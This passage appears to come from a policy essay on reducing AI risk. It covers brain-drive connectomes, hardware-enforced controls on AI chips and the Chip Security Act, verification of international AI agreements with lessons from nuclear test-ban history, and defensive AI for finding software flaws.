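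The 1 percent chance of a useful pause matters most. If it were 10 percent, all the benefits would be ten times larger, and even the billion-dollar programme would roughly break even. But the same pause that made emulation research useful would also make its spillovers more dangerous. Governments can count chips in data centres much more easily than they can police ideas, so a new method copied from the brain might let someone build powerful AI with the smaller computers a pause still allowed.

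The author also leaves out uses for emulations after superintelligence arrives, such as helping humanity decide what it values in the long run. Those uses might be important, but they give little reason to hurry, since superintelligent AI could develop emulations much faster than people can now.

### Mapping the brain's innate drives

Some of the research needed for emulation may be worth funding even if nobody ever emulates a brain. In Byrnes's theory, innate drives such as hunger and the need for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and other parts of the brain, such as the cortex, learn how to satisfy them. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, preferably long before they understand how the cortex learns. Otherwise people might build AI that learns as well as humans do without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

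He argues that connectomes would help with this order. A map of an adult's cortex mostly shows what that person has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of how the learning happened. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades, so another map would add little. The hypothalamus, by contrast, contains hundreds of specialized circuits, and scientists have examined few of them closely except those that matter for a disease, such as the hunger circuits, which are well studied because of obesity. A cheap map of all the circuits would show researchers where to look.

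In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a project of this kind, which would publish connectomes of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts. If one species is sociable and a close relative is not, differences in their wiring might reveal which circuits make animals care about company. Marblestone and Payne hope developers could eventually build similar circuits into AI.

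One reason for caution is that innate drives are useful for alignment mainly if future AI learns in a way that resembles the brain. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and their progress since has made that harder to believe. He also suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. If he is right, researchers might learn from the five small mammals how to recognise the circuits behind such drives, but not which ones people have. Finally, he hoped for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s, but nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain.

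The critics' more general objection is that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra progress in AI in return for what they expected to be a lot of progress in safety, and some of those trade-offs turned out badly. Funders may not be able to tell the good ones from the bad, so the critics would rather avoid them altogether. Byrnes thinks this goes too far, because almost any useful work on alignment carries some risk of helping AI developers. He would accept that risk if the expected benefit to safety were large.

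They could test part of their disagreement using the detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have already published. If AI developers have learned nothing useful from it after several years, that supports Byrnes's view, though a map of a whole brain might still reveal more. A funder who remains unsure could pay for maps of only the hypothalamus and brainstem. Leaving out the cortex would deprive alignment research of little if Byrnes is right about it, and would avoid the most dangerous spillover if he is wrong.

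## Secure AI chips: enforcement built into hardware, and who controls it

Training the most powerful AI systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Governments may be able to control these chips even if they can't stop ideas from spreading, and some researchers want to build the controls into the hardware. The simplest controls would report which country a chip is in. The most ambitious would check what a chip is computing and stop it if the work broke an agreed rule. That could prevent a dangerous training run, but it would also give whoever writes the rules power over everyone who uses the chips.

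### Finding a chip by signal delay

To check where a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so the real limit is usually closer to 500 kilometres.

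Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore but has sent them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Singapore needs at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can't make it seem nearer than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. This check depends on how well the chip protects its key, because anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server.

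The method also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that passes every location check. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a separate rule about such remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

### A processor that checks the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a much more ambitious design called flexHEG, which adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small second chip that monitors what the AI chip does. In one version, it sits on the paths that carry data in and out of the AI chip, so no data can bypass it. The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and should permanently disable the device if anyone tampers with it.

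The guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It can then sign a statement that the owner shows to others, for example that these chips took no part in a run above the limit. It could also block work that breaks the rules. The rules can change after the chip leaves the factory. A chip could also need an operating licence that expires regularly, so refusing to renew it would turn the chip off.

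Changing the built-in software of existing chips would be the quickest way to start. Custom hardware would take longer but be more secure. Aarne and Petrie expect the first versions to be improvised for particular chips and not good enough for rival states to trust. They think a basic system could grow "relatively quickly" and that very high assurance is possible given enough time.

Most of that time would go into persuading suspicious governments that the design has no back door, or hidden way in. Existing security chips mostly guard against commercial threats, and their makers are in a hurry to sell. An open design would be easier to check, but even experts can miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One was DES, from the 1970s. About 15 years later, researchers found that the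 NSA's changes to its inner workings had strengthened it against one kind of attack, although its short key did make it weaker. Suspicion of a design can therefore last for years even when it is partly wrong.

Rival states could instead design the chip together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock itself if the two disagreed, so neither side could secretly exempt itself from the rules. Each side could also add its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie hope that the security parts would cost little compared with the AI chip. They say, for example, that an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 percent would not be fatal to the plan. On $1 billion worth of chips, that would mean spending $100 million on security instead of $50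 million.

Although this arrangement would stop both sides from cheating, it might let each side turn off the other's chips. If a disagreement between the processors locks the device, either side could secretly build its own processor to disagree when it receives a certain signal.

A good design is also not enough if someone tampers with the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker has compromised n devices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.999^n.

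| Compromised devices | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An attacker would need many compromised chips to train a powerful model secretly, so they would probably get caught, provided that inspection finds the fault. Stealing a finished model may take only one compromised chip. Assigning chips to customers at random would help against both, because the attacker couldn't be sure of buying the compromised ones.

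The chips that already exist have no such protection, so somebody would have to keep track of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that all new chips have guarantee processors. After three years the old chips make up only an eighth of the total. But if better methods also each year halve the computing power needed to train a given model, the old chips can by then train a model that would have taken eight times as many chips at the start.

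### From a safer chip to a safer world

Location checks would mainly reduce smuggling. For that to reduce existential risk, the checks have to catch or deter smugglers, having fewer chips has to slow Chinese AI developers, and slower progress in China has to make AI safer. If each step has an even chance of working (an invented figure), all three work one time in eight. The last step may be the weakest, because American companies with a larger lead might use it to work on safety or might use it to get further ahead. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, presents tracking as part of "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Winning that race would not necessarily reduce the risk from AI.

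FlexHEG could prevent an unsafe training run more directly, by blocking it. However, the rule would have to describe the danger in terms a machine can check. A guarantee processor can add up the computing a training run has used, but it cannot reliably detect whether the resulting model is deceptive. A limit on computing power would therefore mostly delay the danger. By the earlier rule for delays, that helps if the risk of the transition falls faster than other risks accumulate.

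Critics also object that any fixed limit on computing power becomes obsolete, since developers need less and less of it to reach a given level of ability. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same improvements help those with the most chips, who will stay ahead and can use their better AI to protect everyone else. So they think it is enough to control the most advanced systems at any given time. This works if defenders can turn a lead in AI into protection, but it is less reassuring for threats like an engineered virus, which a model well behind the leaders might be able to help design.

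A third use is to build trust between states. Two governments might both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each fears that the other will cheat. Signed statements from the chips could show that neither is running a forbidden project, without revealing their other work. This reduces risk only if both governments want an agreement.

### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried to build government access into a chip before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. The split was supposed to reassure people that no single agency could spy on them.

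Few people were reassured, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. The public could get strong encryption in software, with no key for the police, and foreigners had no reason to want a phone that Americans could tap. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part that gave the police access and still have the encryption. A criminal who did this could use the chip to avoid a wiretap, while the police could still tap the calls of law-abiding users. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

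FlexHEG's supporters have already learned some of this, since they want an open design that outsiders can attack and test. The split key is the more worrying precedent because it divided control between two agencies of one government, and people who distrusted that government saw no real division. Splitting control of AI chips would reassure people only if those who share it have opposing interests.

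Clipper also failed because customers could choose other encryption products. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives, so governments could probably impose a mechanism that its buyers don't want. Such a mechanism would be less likely to fail commercially, but abuse of it would be more serious.

### The Chip Security Act

A more modest proposal, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming American law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the following week, by 42 votes to none according to Ripon Advance's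 *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

Smugglers can fool physical inspections. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A location check would be harder to fool this way because a dummy server can't sign a random number with a real chip's key.

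Huizenga's version, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require every advanced AI chip exported for use in data centres to have a "chip security mechanism", but this wouldn't have to be location verification. It could instead be regular audits or a trusted company's assurance that it still has all its chips. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would do nothing about a dangerous training run by an American company.

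The requirement would take effect within a year of the bill becoming law. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to impose them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not take effect until December 2030. Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that some of these deadlines are later than the likely arrival of very powerful AI. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

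The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra employees, and that the bill's new legal duties would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. The private figure excludes the cost of any security measures required for an export licence, because the law on such estimates doesn't count licence conditions as duties. The mechanisms themselves could cost more.

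The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

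Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 it said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool, so that the government could audit where the chips are. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He described Fleet Intelligence as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It is still uncertain how well the tool works against an owner who controls the machine and is determined to fake its location.

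### China's suspicions

China reacted long before any requirement existed. In July 2025, two months after Huizenga introduced the bill, China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. The next month, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to optional software that customers control.

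Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so their concern about back doors may have been partly an excuse. Still, a rival can respond to a switch that doesn't exist if it thinks one could be added later. Nvidia's tracking tool gives it some reason to think so, because the tool went from optional to compulsory for certain customers in less than a year.

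To calm such fears, Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a device that stops a chip from working outside a certain area. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks. But the text doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring these things, and it leaves Commerce's other powers over exports intact. The later assessments must also consider methods of preventing "unauthorized use". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that other controls might follow location tracking.

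On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. But as of 4 December, Congress had not released the bill's final text or voted on it.

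### Who holds the switch

Even location checks involve some surveillance. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of where every covered chip abroad is and who uses it, and that record would be valuable to a foreign spy. A guarantee processor would be much more intrusive, because it has access to the data going through the chip. If that data leaked, it could expose trade secrets or an entire AI model. A well-designed processor would report only whether the chip had followed the rules.

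A switch that can turn chips off is even more dangerous. An intruder who gained control of it could shut down hospitals, banks or an army's computers all at once. A government could use it to disable the chips of rivals or domestic opponents while keeping its own running. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, that might let the government dominate everyone else permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

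Suppose, with invented figures, that powerful AI carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Chips that only report violations would cut this to 9.5 percent, and chips that also block them would cut it to 9 percent. Blocking chips are better than ordinary chips if the chance that somebody uses them to create a permanent tyranny is below about 1.1 percent. But if reporting-only chips add no such danger, blocking chips are better than those only if the chance is below about 0.55 percent. Supporters of blocking chips should therefore compare them with the best chips that can't block, rather than with doing nothing.

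To guard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie propose that no single party should be able to change the rules. A new set of rules would need the agreement of several approvers, or of a large majority of members, and would expire after a limited time unless they renewed it. If they couldn't agree, the chips would return to a baseline set of rules, which would also serve as a bill of rights. Some rules could also limit which future rules are allowed.

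This is much better than one government holding the key, as long as the approvers are genuine rivals. But the expiry dates make the baseline very important. If it is loose, a government that dislikes the current limits can refuse to renew them and go back to training what it likes. A strict baseline lets a government that depends less on AI hurt the others by refusing to renew. The approvers would have to agree on a baseline that nobody gains much by returning to, which seems hard to do before they know what AI will be able to do.

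The approvers would also protect governments from each other more than they would protect anyone else. Aarne and Petrie say that countries outside the two main blocs could trust a chip with parts from both, as long as they trust the blocs not to collude. Two superpowers that wanted to keep AI to themselves would have a strong reason to collude. Citizens whose government is an approver would have no vote either, unless their country's laws gave them one.

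### Rival chips and freer trade

Buyers who don't want chips that report to Washington can look for others. Any country that can make its own AI chips could leave out the guarantee processor, and Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism would stop it. In July 2026 Beijing called the American chip measures a threat to global supply chains, according to the headline of Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

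Location checks probably change little for China itself. American export controls already give it a strong reason to build its own chips, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there. The checks could make more difference in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, where buyers can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to waive the rules if they badly hurt American companies' ability to compete, among other conditions. The tracking might therefore disappear once foreign chips became good enough to compete, although by then it would cover less of the world's computing power.

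Making the chip trade safer also increases it. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts faster diffusion of AI as a benefit of hardware checks. It may well be a benefit for economic growth, but its effect on existential risk is less clear. More sales fund the development of better chips and models, and put large numbers of chips in more hands. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.21 percentage points per year, bringing dangerous AI forward by three months would add about 0.05 percentage points of risk. That could easily cancel the small reduction that might come from less smuggling.

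The US Air Force made a similar trade when it introduced real missile codes so that it could employ fewer crews. The government could avoid this trade with chips by using location checks only to enforce the existing export limits. But the prospect of selling to more countries is one of the main reasons chip companies have to accept the checks.

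## Verification tools: does being able to check make agreements happen

Verification is evidence that lets one party to an agreement check whether another is keeping it. A verification tool protects nobody on its own. It lowers existential risk only if governments make an agreement that would otherwise have failed, or keep one that would otherwise have collapsed, and only if that agreement makes the world safer. For new agreements, the benefit is

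(chance of an agreement with the tool − chance without it) × risk the agreement removes

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement to slow down AI would reduce existential risk by 2 percentage points. A verification tool that raises the chance of such an agreement from 5 to 10 percent would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If neither government wants an agreement, even a perfect tool would not reduce the risk.

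Supporters of verification research often point to nuclear weapons. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo credits verification technologies with making extraordinary cooperation on nuclear development possible. The long effort to ban nuclear tests is a good check on that claim, because scientists became much better at detecting explosions while governments were still arguing about the ban.

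### Three inspections or seven

In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as effectively one between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *GENEVA REPORT*.

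Underground tests were hard to verify. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test mainly produces seismic waves like those of a small earthquake. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look the same as explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site of each suspicious event and search 40 to 80 square miles, because instruments could not locate it more precisely (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*). These estimates relied on data from a single underground explosion, and within months further American tests suggested that they were too optimistic.

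The negotiators then argued about who would do the checking. The Soviet Union wanted its own citizens to run the posts on its territory, while the United States and Britain wanted international staff. *DEADLOCK AT GENEVA* reports that the Soviet side asked how it could be sure such staff wouldn't cover up Western cheating. The Soviets also suspected that inspectors would be spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated that he might accept two or three inspections a year, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The Americans wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept and that neither came from a seismologist.

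The difference still mattered, though how much depended on the seismology. Suppose the Soviet Union carried out five secret tests a year, and inspectors chose at random among all the events that might be tests. The table shows the chance that they would visit at least one real test site. (The figures are invented.)

| Suspicious events, including the five tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
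| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 92% | 100% |

With better instruments to rule out most earthquakes, three inspections would have been more useful than seven without them. That could have made the Soviet offer acceptable, at least to Americans whose real objection was the risk of cheating.

Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground tests. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two countries each carried out more tests after it than before. It may also have made a full ban less likely, because fallout had alarmed the public most.

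### What better seismology changed

Governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996, after the Cold War ended. By then, an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring such a ban. Daley cites this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement.

The monitoring network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete, and about nine-tenths of these facilities are already in place. Its designers wanted it to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and in many regions it can detect much smaller ones. In 2006, when the network was only partly built, about 20 stations detected a North Korean test of less than a kiloton.

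A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In an American experiment in 1966, this made the seismic signal about 70 times weaker, so a one-kiloton test might look like one of about 14 tons. But the country would have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Supporters and opponents of a test ban could both cite real science, and could disagree for decades about how likely such cheating was.

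Even with this network, the 1996 treaty has never come into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents there doubted that anyone could verify it, but they also wanted to keep the option of testing old warheads. Better seismology could address only the first objection, and only partly, because the treaty bans even explosions too small for any network to detect. In 2019 the head of US military intelligence said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests.

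The network has probably still done some good. No country except North Korea is known to have carried out a full-scale test this century, and governments that are holding back can see that their rivals are too. It is unclear how much of that restraint is due to the network, because the major powers can also study their weapons with computers, and testing would bring political backlash. The network detected all six North Korean tests but did not prevent them.

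Better detection did not produce a full ban on nuclear tests by itself. In 1963, what each side could check largely determined which tests they banned, but the Cuban missile crisis probably had more influence on when they reached a deal.

### When checking reveals too much

The Soviet fear of spies is an example of a more general problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the other side could use it to win a war or an arms race, and that sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

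They use a model in which one country might secretly build a weapon and another tries to catch it. Let p be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d the chance that the other side detects one that hasn't succeeded yet, and k the cost of trying. Let S be the value of the deal to the cheater, and G the gain from having the weapon. Leaving out the discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if

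(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

The left side is the value of the deal multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapon works and everyone finds out or because the other side detects the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from trying.

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 30, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If it is worth 60, the chance has to be 44 percent. A country whose satellites and spies would catch 30 percent of attempts could accept a deal without inspections in the first case, but not in the second. Inspections could make a deal possible in the second case by raising the chance to 44 percent, unless they also revealed so much that the inspecting country would rather attack than keep the deal.

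Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Checking those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows that better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem of checking compliance without exposing military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The sensor was only part of the reason for the deal, because Soviet leaders had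 also decided by then that their military was exaggerating the danger of inspections.

The problem may have contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The sites inspectors most wanted to see included his palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

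Coe and Vaynman conclude that countries would always make a deal if monitoring revealed nothing of value beyond whether they were complying. This assumes that weapons are an expense both sides would like to avoid. AI also earns money and cures diseases, so both sides would give up more by agreeing to limit it. A country might also expect a lead in AI to become permanent, which would give it little reason to agree to limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides have to be open to a nuclear weapons deal before it matters whether anyone can enforce it.

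### Checking AI from outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for AI. Companies would declare their large groups of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would have to check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. A cheater will try to evade the weakest of these checks. If inspectors catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres (invented figures), a careful cheater will use a hidden data centre and face about a 20 percent chance of getting caught.

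To check the declared work, inspectors could repeat some of it. A company training a model would save copies of it along the way. Inspectors would pick random stretches of training between copies, rerun them on computers they trust, and check whether the results roughly match. If 1 percent of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. However, a company may be able to fake results that pass this test, a problem researchers have not fully solved. This method also can't detect undeclared work.

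Power meters could help detect undeclared work. If a data centre uses much more electricity than its declared work needs, or the declared work takes suspiciously long, the chips may be doing something else. But the estimates would be imprecise. With an error of 5 percent (again an invented figure), an operator could hide work on 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale in the plan. Devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips would reveal more, but the strongest versions would require new networking hardware. The flexHEG design for secure chips uses a closely related idea.

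Satellites can help find hidden data centres, but they can't show what those centres are computing, and they might miss one that is underground or looks like an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. They put more trust in tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, with inspectors checking that each sampled chip is where its owner says it is.

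Finally, employees could report violations. Governments could let inspectors meet staff regularly in private, keep those who report violations anonymous and pay them rewards. In a crude model where each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent with 300 employees and 18 percent with 20. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but a government that wanted to cheat could use a small, loyal group and watch them closely. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

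### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the option closest to being ready, since these need no new technology, but they can't say how well the programmes would work. They think cheaters could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. As of early 2025, most of the specific problems they list were receiving little or no work. Precise monitoring might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

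Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would produce a complete verification system that rival governments would accept. Companies might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Both estimates depend on political will.

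Their proposal is meant to avoid revealing too much. While a data centre works, its equipment produces short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that can be used later to check the data but don't reveal it. The owner later gives the real data to a separate data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the results. Someone would still have to make sure that the equipment recorded everything and that the shared data centre didn't leak data.

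Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing anyone's secrets. Daley doubts that they could protect secrets completely. Even a series of simple reports that a laboratory followed the rules might show how often it runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and could analyse them again years later with better AI. If a government responds by sharing less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and may demand more access, so better analytical tools can make an agreement harder to reach.

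Any fixed limit on computing power eventually becomes obsolete, so Baker and colleagues see verification mainly as a way to keep track of the most advanced AI while people prepare defences.

### False assurance and delay

Verification can make people too confident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and that inspections would catch a cheater 80 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, it should lower its estimate to about 5 percent. But if the rival has found a way to reduce the chance of detection to 30 percent, the right estimate is 15 percent. The government might then cut its own safety measures or defences when it shouldn't. (All these figures are invented.)

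Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they inspected. An AI inspector who checked only declared data centres could miss secret work in the same way. One remedy is to have independent experts try to defeat the verification system before anyone relies on it, and to tell governments what it can't detect.

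Waiting for better tools also has a downside, because governments may lose interest in an agreement in the meantime. Suppose an agreement using today's imperfect methods would remove 1 percentage point of risk, and one using much better methods in five years would remove 2. Waiting is better only if the chance that governments will still want an agreement by then is above 50 percent. If the chance that they lose interest is the same each year, it has to be below about 13 percent a year. This invented example leaves out the risk of having no agreement during those five years, so it makes waiting look better than it is. Opponents of an agreement can also cite every possible way of cheating as a reason to demand more research.

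Instead of waiting, governments could sign a modest agreement now and strengthen it later. The second step may take a long time, as it did with nuclear testing, where the full ban came 33 years after the partial one.

### The talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but made no binding agreement on AI (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In November they met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips just before that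 meeting.

After the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would need access to weapons and command systems, and even then could hardly tell whether an officer had thought about a decision or just pressed a button. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of serious effort. Rules for data centres would be much easier to check, but the two governments have not announced any.

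For now, then, politics seems a bigger obstacle than technology. A promise nobody can check may still help if it starts a conversation between the two militaries, but it would be dangerous for either to relax its precautions because of the promise. The safety channel needs less verification, because a government can benefit from a warning about an accident without knowing everything its rival is doing.

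Research on verification could still be worthwhile, because governments may change their minds faster than engineers can build a monitoring system. The United States and China could test sensors together on an ordinary data centre without first agreeing on any limits. They would learn what the sensors miss and what confidential information they reveal. If an AI disaster or a near miss made both governments want a treaty, they would probably start with whatever they could already check, as the nuclear powers did in 1963.

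## Defensive AI: finding flaws before attackers do

A company can use AI to repair its own software without anyone else's cooperation, whereas an agreement to limit AI needs rivals to cooperate. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider steal data or take control of a computer. AI can now find these flaws in large numbers. If defenders find and fix them first, attackers have fewer to exploit. But an attacker can search the same code with a similar model, so the net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have these models.

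### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

The offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to prevent the attack, can change even if the weapons don't. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens to the balance when both sides scale up what they are already doing. They find that in some kinds of conflict, scaling up helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Their simplest illustration is a border wall, where half a wall achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as effective.

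With software, an attacker wants flaws that the defender has missed. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, in which each side independently finds a share f and the defender fixes everything it finds. (The figures are invented, but the formula follows from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when both sides make the same effort.) The attacker finds 100f flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − f of those, so the attacker keeps

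100f(1 − f)

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender search independently, the attacker finds, on average, 9 flaws that the defender misses when each side finds 10 percent, 25 when each finds 50 percent, and 9 again when each finds 90 percent. When both sides search poorly, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can still use nearly all the flaws it finds. When both search very well, the defender misses very few.

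Nine flaws may still be too many, because an attacker sometimes needs only one. In this example, the attacker is left with about one flaw only when both sides find 99 percent.

The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In reality they add them all the time, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. But AI could help defenders more than the formula predicts. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the defender can fix those. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this plausible in 2019.

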